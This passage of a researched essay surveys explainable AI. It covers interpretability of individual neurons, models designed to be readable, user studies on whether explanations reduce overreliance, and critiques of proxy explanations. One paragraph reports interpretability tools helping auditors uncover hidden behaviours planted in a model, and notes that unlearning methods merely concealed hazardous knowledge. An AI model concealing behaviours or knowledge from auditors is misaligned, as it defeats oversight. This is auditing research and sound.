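In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. The essay had particular weight because Cammarata had helped to develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and had co-written some of the work that persuaded the field that neurons were too tangled to interpret. Ehsan and Riedl took their example of neuron 2142 from an OpenAI research project on neurons that Cammarata had apparently started. In 2023 that project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

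The essay begins with InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons became the standard example of an incoherent neuron because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In a second famous example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Superposition predicts that later neurons will combine those signals to recover the car, but when Cammarata rechecked, none did.

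For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons that look incoherent grew by "recursive generalization". For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find no connection between the texts that activate it.

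The percentages depend on judgments about how strong an activation must be to count and how broad a single job can be. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the essay a working hypothesis, and warns against relying on a single score for how readable a network is.

The first replies were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly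 right. A person could know what activates every neuron and still not know how the model combines thousands of them to write a sentence.

Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in computing power.

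They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because a description that mentions Colorado is enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from almost anything else. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that a model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they judged repairable. Descriptions that merely sounded convincing would not have achieved this, so the result partly addresses the worry about dead salmon.

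### How many neurons an answer needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from a single model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
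|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token. The trend suggests that larger models will be harder to explain this way, even if every neuron has a clear label. The count is an upper limit on what a person would have to read, because much of this activity concerns grammar and other matters unrelated to their question.

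inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left out an expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where it may not hold, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

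In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and how neurons affect a model's output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.

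Their work on factual recall also shows why labels are not enough. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of them had some connection to the fact. The individual parts are therefore more readable than Ehsan and Riedl expected, but an explanation still has to select a few of them and show how they work together. The Dallas graph did this for one short question, with hours of human help.

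### Language models built to be readable

Developers could also design models to be easier to read, which was one of DARPA's original strategies. In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack, a model that gives each word several fixed "sense vectors", lists of numbers that represent different aspects of its meaning and use. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, so researchers can see what each sense contributes and adjust that contribution. Hewitt's team reduced gender bias by weakening one sense of the words for certain professions. The Backpack needed 170 million parameters to predict text as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. It is also only partly readable, because an ordinary network still sets the weights in the sum.

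In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took a more radical approach by training language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a Python program. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could follow some of them completely. However, the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. That makes the method impractical for commercial chatbots, though researchers might still learn from a small, readable model what to look for in a large one.

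A model may not have to perform worse to be readable. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After changes to its architecture that other researchers had invented to help deep networks learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. The same changes served both learning and readability, although DARPA had expected a trade-off between the two. However, InceptionV1 is a small image classifier, and no one has shown that a leading language model can become readable without performing worse.

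### What engineers and users can do with the results

Engineers can already use some of these findings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons according to what activates them and what they add to the output. Without any labelled examples, these neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained for the task. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of them appeared only to hide it. These tools are useful but fall well short of the reliable detection that Anthropic hoped to have by 2027.

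In the loan example, an engineer worried about postcodes could delete the postcode from the prompt and run the model again. But the model might still infer the neighbourhood from another clue, such as the name of the applicant's school, and the engineer could easily fail to think of every such clue. If the engineer can find a feature for poor neighbourhoods, they can suppress it and see whether the probability of refusal falls, whichever part of the prompt activated it.

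It would help the applicant to know that their neighbourhood had counted against them in the model's assessment, and the experiment would give the bank grounds for telling them so. They would have no use for the feature's number or its connections. Ehsan and Riedl's question about neuron 2142 is therefore a better argument against showing people raw findings than against the research that produces them. The bank would still have to run the experiment, translate the result accurately and be willing to disclose it.

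The benefit to the student is less clear. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku found a possible cause of errors like the invented authors in ChatGPT's summary. By default, some of the model's features lead it to decline to answer, but features for familiar names suppress them. This could happen even when a name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person, and the model then made something up. ChatGPT may work differently. Even if it doesn't, a student who learned about this mechanism would still not know which parts of the summary to believe. A warning beside the doubtful names might help, but an engineer would have to build it, and someone would have to test whether students paid attention to it.

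Whether mechanistic interpretability counts as XAI depends on the question its researchers are asking. An attribution graph explains why a model gave one answer and not another, which is what XAI set out to do, and it does so for engineers, who were always part of XAI's audience. The brain scan that Amodei hopes for would instead work like a safety inspection, showing what a model is liable to do in future, and could succeed without explaining any individual answer. Work of that kind belongs to a separate field that shares some of XAI's methods. Mechanistic interpretability has not taken over the job of explaining decisions to applicants and students, because its researchers seldom attempt it.

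## Whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers

People who can't inspect a chatbot's network still have to decide whether to believe its answers. Researchers have tested whether explanations help them do this, first with classifiers and more recently with language models.

### Trust and reliance

Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence on it. An explanation can raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one, so an explanation doesn't succeed just by raising trust.

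People's opinions of explanations also differ from how they act on them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patient cases. An AI's suggested doses influenced their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to have changed their prescriptions because of them.

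*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with a language model. The study gave 26 researchers an interface that splits the model's answer into separate claims and marks those that the source papers don't support. Participants trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they did not change significantly more of its text when editing, apparently because checking was hard work and they had little time.

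To measure reliance directly, researchers set tasks with known answers, make sure the AI gets some of them wrong, and record which answers people accept. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose the AI is right in a share q of cases, and people accept a share a of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The share of cases in which they rely on it appropriately is

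R = qa + (1 − q)(1 − w).

This figure can rise even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. R is then 66%. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, R rises to 72%. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change would leave R at 60%. The difference between the two acceptance rates, a − w, is a better measure of people's judgment, and it stays at 20 points in all these cases.

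*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### The record with classifiers

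*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research, which found that people were more likely overall to accept an AI's recommendation if it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Explanations could therefore improve decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong. In other studies, they made little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

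The study of 457 clinicians that Afroogh and colleagues cite against XAI is less damning than it first appears. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked the clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

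The 9.1-point drop is therefore not evidence that explanations made things worse. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), but a moderate benefit remains possible.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did show the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, clinicians had to notice what the image highlighted, realise that it had no bearing on the diagnosis, and give the prediction less weight. Evidently, most did not complete these steps.

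### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call these details explanations because they give reasons to believe the answer, even if they don't accurately describe how the model produced it. Users may not notice this distinction. In a preliminary study with 16 people, nine interpreted ChatGPT's responses as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers.

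In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional AI called Theta, not knowing that it was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some links to three sources, and some both. The responses came from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

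| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When nothing was added to the AI's answers, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Comparing rows is therefore more informative than looking at the figures in any single row.

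Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 8.7 points when there were sources but only 4.6 points when there were none, and the smaller increase could be chance in samples of this size. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

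Sources alone worked better, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Explanations can still be worth adding, though. Adding one to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 when Theta was wrong. If those effects were the same for other AIs, the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. On questions that a chatbot usually gets right, people who accept its answers more readily will make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of its errors.

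Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Clicking was voluntary, so part of the difference may be that more careful people chose to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might not help, and could make a wrong answer look more credible.

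Visible contradictions also reduced overreliance. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. Even so, if a chatbot learned to write more consistent explanations without becoming more accurate, readers would lose a useful warning. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them.

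### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for answers that people could rarely check themselves. They showed high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

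Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two, and a larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
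|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's results do not support the sharp contrast its abstract draws between two-sided explanations and other kinds. According to the abstract, chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and only two-sided explanations genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the chain of thought judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as the two-sided group. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones.

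Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They state in the introduction that chains of thought and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. In their results, however, false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%), compared with one-sided arguments (43.9%), chains of thought (41.9%) and two-sided explanations (40.9%).

Most of these differences could also be chance. Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about

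√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. A difference needs to be about twice that size to stand out from chance. Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with no explanation, which is well short of this. The largest changes were the increases in acceptance of right answers, by 14.6 points with the chain of thought and 13.6 with one-sided arguments. Even these are borderline, because each person made several judgments, which probably makes the true error larger. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results.

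Two-sided explanations may still be worth developing, but the ones in this study had a weakness. In the paper's example, R1 has correctly solved an integral. The argument against its solution lists mistakes that someone could make, such as treating an even function as odd, but does not identify one that R1 made. A reader who can't do the calculation learns only that errors are possible. This general doubt helps when half the answers are wrong, but would help much less with a model that is nearly always right.

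Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after R1 had answered. When people found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and 55.8% of their judgments were correct, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. A developer who chose explanations by these ratings would favour those that made people agree with the AI.

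Other evidence supports the worry about persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and people's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Evidence without a recommendation

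Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the problem is giving people a recommendation and then defending it. People who see a recommendation first tend to fixate on it and neglect the alternatives. The explanation supports the same option, so it does little to help someone who disagrees develop a better one. Many people also ignore the explanation. Miller describes expert board-game players who used an AI assistant but mostly did not engage with its recommendations or the reasons for them.

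One response is "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the AI's recommendation, for instance by asking them to make their own decision first. Miller reports that this slightly reduced overreliance in experiments by Buçinca and co-workers, but did not significantly improve performance. Participants also liked the most effective designs least.

Miller's own proposal, "evaluative AI", often leaves out the recommendation. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence for and against it. Miller thinks experts already work this way, using intuition to find a few likely options and then looking for evidence to support or rule out each one. The "dead" in the paper's title applies only to explanations that defend a recommendation, and only in some situations. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently, have time to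 consider and are accountable for.

Le and colleagues built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

which is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true. Suppose a loan officer is considering whether an applicant will default. If 40% of borrowers who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay, a missed payment has a weight of log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 in favour of default. If 30% of defaulters and 45% of the others have been customers for ten years, a long history as a customer has a weight of log(0.30/0.45) = −0.41.

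The two weights sum to 0.98, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. If one borrower in ten defaults, the applicant's risk rises from 10% to about 23%. Adding the weights is valid only if the two facts are independent both among defaulters and among those who repay, and the classifier Le and colleagues used makes this assumption. The officer can also disregard evidence that seems irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor assessing a mole who ignores the hair around it, even though the model gives the hair a high weight. The clinicians who saw explanations of the biased AI needed to make this sort of correction.

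To test the system, Le and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group, the evaluative one, saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction. The evaluative group made better decisions than either of the others. It relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but was slightly more likely to reject correct ones.

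These results are encouraging, but they do not show that hiding the recommendation helped, because the evaluative group also saw evidence about every option, while the others saw evidence about only one. Separating the two effects would require an extra group that sees both the recommendation and all the evidence.

The approach also requires more effort from its users. When Miller described the two kinds of adviser to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred the one that gives a recommendation and defends it. But stating a preference at a talk takes no effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people making real decisions may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Evaluative AI suits a doctor choosing between diagnoses better than a student who wants a summary of a paper, because the student has no hypotheses to compare.

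### Warnings about uncertain answers

Chatbots can also flag doubtful answers or parts of answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues review several experiments with such cues. Expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance in one, and highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors in another. In a third, marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but often took people more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, since people rejected more wrong answers but may have rejected more right ones too. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research on classifiers, which found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions.

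Warnings about where an answer came from may work better. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of AI-generated responses to the same query and asked which they trusted more. In each pair, one response drew on relevant passages, while the other was incomplete or came from the model's memory. Participants then saw each pair again with accurate notes about each response, for example that it had no traceable origin. They chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them.

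That is a large improvement, but some of the notes nearly gave away which response was worse. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants also dismissed sources as unnecessary for questions of opinion, and some preferred the worse response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### When checking becomes easier

Some studies with favourable results tested explanations only where they could do little harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* likewise attributes the benefit to correct advice. The doctors who benefited worked in internal and emergency medicine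 and had more room to improve than the radiologists in the study. These results show that explanations can reduce underreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on this idea, hypothesising that a system should show supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

Catching errors is harder, and whether an explanation helps depends largely on whether it makes the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, cited by Palod and colleagues, argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone. A simple calculation suggests why. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the loss from accepting a wrong answer, exceeds the value of the time and effort the check takes. In the exam experiment, half the answers were wrong and a mistaken judgment cost 25 cents, so a perfect check was worth at most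 about 12.5 cents. An argument about an integral did little to make checking easier for someone who couldn't follow the calculus. In the Brazil example, the explanation supplied two population figures, and dividing one by the other was enough to expose the error.

The same reasoning applies to several of the other results. Neurosurgeons can already examine the whole scan, so a map of the areas that influenced the AI saves them little work. Clinicians could spot a bias in their images only if they already knew what a sound model should rely on. The researchers who used PaperTrail could see which claims lacked support, but still had to read the papers and rewrite the text. The explanations that make checking easier will differ between tasks, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

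Like a proof, an explanation can make an answer easier to check whether or not the explanation is faithful, and some faithful explanations don't help with checking. If a bank correctly reports that an applicant's postcode influenced its model, the applicant has grounds to object but still can't tell whether the model's estimate of their risk is accurate. If the bank instead reports that it refused the loan because their income is £30,000, they can check that figure against their payslips and may find that it is wrong.

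The student whose homework summary contains invented authors needs something equally easy to check. A link from the authors' names to the paper's title page would let the student find the mistake in seconds, if they clicked on it. Another paragraph defending the summary would probably make it more convincing.

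## Arguments that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal

Afroogh and colleagues think that XAI can't be fixed by building better explanations, which is one possible response to the mixed results of user studies. They list 13 problems with XAI, including two paradoxes, and compare reforming it to improving the walls and stairs of a house with faulty foundations.

They follow DARPA in treating users' trust as XAI's main purpose, but other researchers disagree. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, not be designed to compel trust. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it makes people distrust a bad model. Studies in which explanations failed to raise trust are then evidence only against using them to increase trust. The two paradoxes are a more serious threat to XAI because they don't depend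 on what explanations are for.

### Whether a simple explanation has to be false

The first argument, the deep-superficial paradox, is that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both accurate and simple enough for readers to follow.

Road maps are simplifications too. At a scale of 1:50,000, a line one millimetre wide represents a strip of land 50 metres across, much wider than most roads. Drivers aren't misled, because they use the line to see where the road goes. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain leaves out almost everything the weather model computed, but anyone can test it by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast.

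Afroogh and colleagues criticize simple explanations for giving too little information and for misrepresenting the model. Only the second fault makes an explanation false, but the first can still make it useless. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two saliency maps for a picture of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but neither helps anyone understand why it classified the image as a husky rather than a flute.

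A simplification is therefore acceptable if it keeps what the reader asked about and its error is known. Afroogh and colleagues rightly complain that XAI methods seldom come with performance guarantees. This is a strong objection to current practice, but it doesn't show that every readable explanation is false, and researchers can answer it by measuring the error.

### The proxy paradox

The second paradox concerns proxy models. Let M₁ be a black box and M₂ a proxy that someone has built to explain it. Afroogh and colleagues define the set of incomplete proxies as

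P = {M₂ | M₂ does not completely and faithfully match M₁}.

A proxy is complete if it represents how every part of M₁ works in enough detail, and faithful if its internal process is approximately the same as M₁'s. If M₂ is in P, they argue, its relationship to M₁ is unclear, and a third model, M₃, has to explain it. If M₃ is also incomplete, it needs an M₄, and so on without end. If M₃ is complete, it makes M₁ interpretable, so nobody needs a proxy. If M₂ itself is complete, the proxy is superfluous from the start. In symbols,

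(M₂ ∈ P → self-elimination ∨ infinite regress) ∧ (M₂ ∉ P → self-elimination).

They compare this to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. The proxy argument produces no such contradiction. At worst, it shows that proxies are either never finished or no longer needed.

The regress also depends on assuming that only another model can clarify how a proxy relates to the original, but measurement can do this too. Suppose a bank runs its network and a short list of rules on 1,000 recent applications, and they agree on 950. The true rate of agreement for applications like these is then probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. Nobody needs a third model to understand that figure. When an applicant asks about a refusal, the bank can also check whether the rules and the network agree on that application.

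Rudin objects that if a proxy disagrees with the original model 10% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and people can't trust them. Average agreement can also be high even when the proxy is often wrong in the cases that matter most. Afroogh and colleagues point out that proxies tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary. In the bank's test, the rules might match the network on 891 of 900 clear-cut applications but only 59 of 100 borderline ones, which is still 950 of 1,000 overall. People who narrowly missed approval have the most reason to appeal, so the bank should measure agreement on borderline cases separately.

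Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Even a high rate of agreement between the two models would not have settled this. Someone with access to COMPAS could settle it by checking whether race is an input and, if so, changing only that input to see whether the score changes. Measuring agreement can therefore end the regress for claims about what a model decides, but testing claims about its reasons requires experiments on the model itself.

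The other branch of the argument describes a successful explanation. Imagine that a bank's network has a billion parameters but refuses exactly those applicants who earn under £25,000 or have missed three payments. Afroogh and colleagues would reply that such a network was never truly a black box. But nobody could read the rule from its parameters. The proxy revealed it, and the bank could now replace the network with the rule.

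*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that if an explanation is simpler than the model it explains by more than a fixed constant c, the two give different outputs for at least one input. The paper measures the complexity K(f) of a model f by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g with K(g) < K(f) − c matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

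This holds for every method of explanation, including ones not yet invented. But it limits only the length of the shortest exact description, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters, as in the imaginary bank. It also guarantees only that a shorter description will disagree with the model on at least one input, which may be one that nobody would ever use. General chatbots have absorbed so many facts that a short, exact proxy for a whole one is almost certainly impossible, but such a proxy may be possible for a narrow model or for a single behaviour of a chatbot.

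### Whether explanations work only when nobody needs them

Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist, spoke at an XAI workshop in December 2023, and Jessica Hullman summarised the talk on a statistics blog. Von Luxburg argued that explanation methods have useful guarantees only for simple models, which people could understand anyway. For example, SHAP correctly recovers each variable's contribution when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable. When variables interact, a complete account needs a score for each interaction. With 20 variables, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

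Günther, Szabados, von Luxburg and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into theorems in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the set of models a reader thinks the bank might be using. Learning the decision in one case rules out some of these models, and an explanation of that decision may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for a random sample of other cases.

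For instance, suppose a reader knows only that a credit score stays very close to a straight line as income rises. Tiny wiggles could give the score any slope at £30,000, even a downward one, so learning that slope doesn't help the reader predict the score at £31,000. It does help if the reader also knows that the slope can change only slowly. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for several common explanation methods.

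| Explanation of one decision | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and can change only slowly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| A rule that usually gives the same decision | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
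| A change that would reverse the decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree's depth is limited, or the output can change only slowly |

These theorems don't quite justify the slogan that explanations work only when nobody needs them, because a model can be simple in the technical sense and still be unreadable. A tree with a depth of 20 can have more than a million endpoints, too many for a person to study, yet SHAP counts as informative for such trees. But the information may be slight, since the definition requires only that the explanation rule something out.

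An "uninformative" explanation can also be useful. If the bank correctly tells an applicant that it would have approved the same application with an income of £45,000, the applicant has learned something about the model. This doesn't count as informative under the definition because a random sample will almost never include that exact application. But the applicant may come back a year older and earning £45,500, and the model might reject this slightly different application. The bank could solve the problem by establishing a rule without exceptions, namely that the model approves every income above £45,000 for applicants whose other details fall within a stated range. Günther and colleagues likewise recommend adding information about how stable a model's decisions are.

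Their results cover tabular data and explanations of individual decisions. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, they are a strong argument against relying on such explanations alone, but they don't apply to explanations that trace a network's internal steps.

### Karimi's standard for a correct explanation

Many researchers blame XAI's disagreements on the lack of a correct answer for judging explanations. Amir-Hossein Karimi, a co-author of the paper by Afroogh and colleagues, thinks a correct answer exists. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) identifies it as the causal model of the system someone is asking about. A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and outside factors. People can use the model to work out what would happen if someone changed a variable.

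Suppose a bank calculates

score = income in thousands of pounds + 3 × years in current job

and approves applicants who score at least 60. Someone who earns £30,000 and has been in the same job for five years scores 45. The bank can truthfully say that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. But if the applicant gets that income by changing jobs, their years in the job fall to zero and they score 45 again. A causal model that included the effect of changing jobs would have predicted the second refusal.

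Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to six kinds of question, including why a model made a decision and how the decision would have differed with another input. The proofs are unlikely to persuade a sceptic, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the answer the true causal model gives. The proof of necessity also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi responds that the theorems define an ideal for researchers to approximate, and concedes that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another.

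How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the question. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about the world, and data about the world often fit several causal models equally well. If people in one postcode miss more payments, the cause could be something about the area, or a hidden factor that leads people both to live there and to miss payments.

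The first question is about the bank's system. Its developers already have an exact causal model of that system, which is the computation itself. They can change any value in a network and see what happens. Karimi regards mechanistic interpretability as successful causal discovery of this kind, but considers its results too detailed for people to understand. Karimi therefore recommends "causal abstraction", which groups many small parts of a network into a few meaningful variables.

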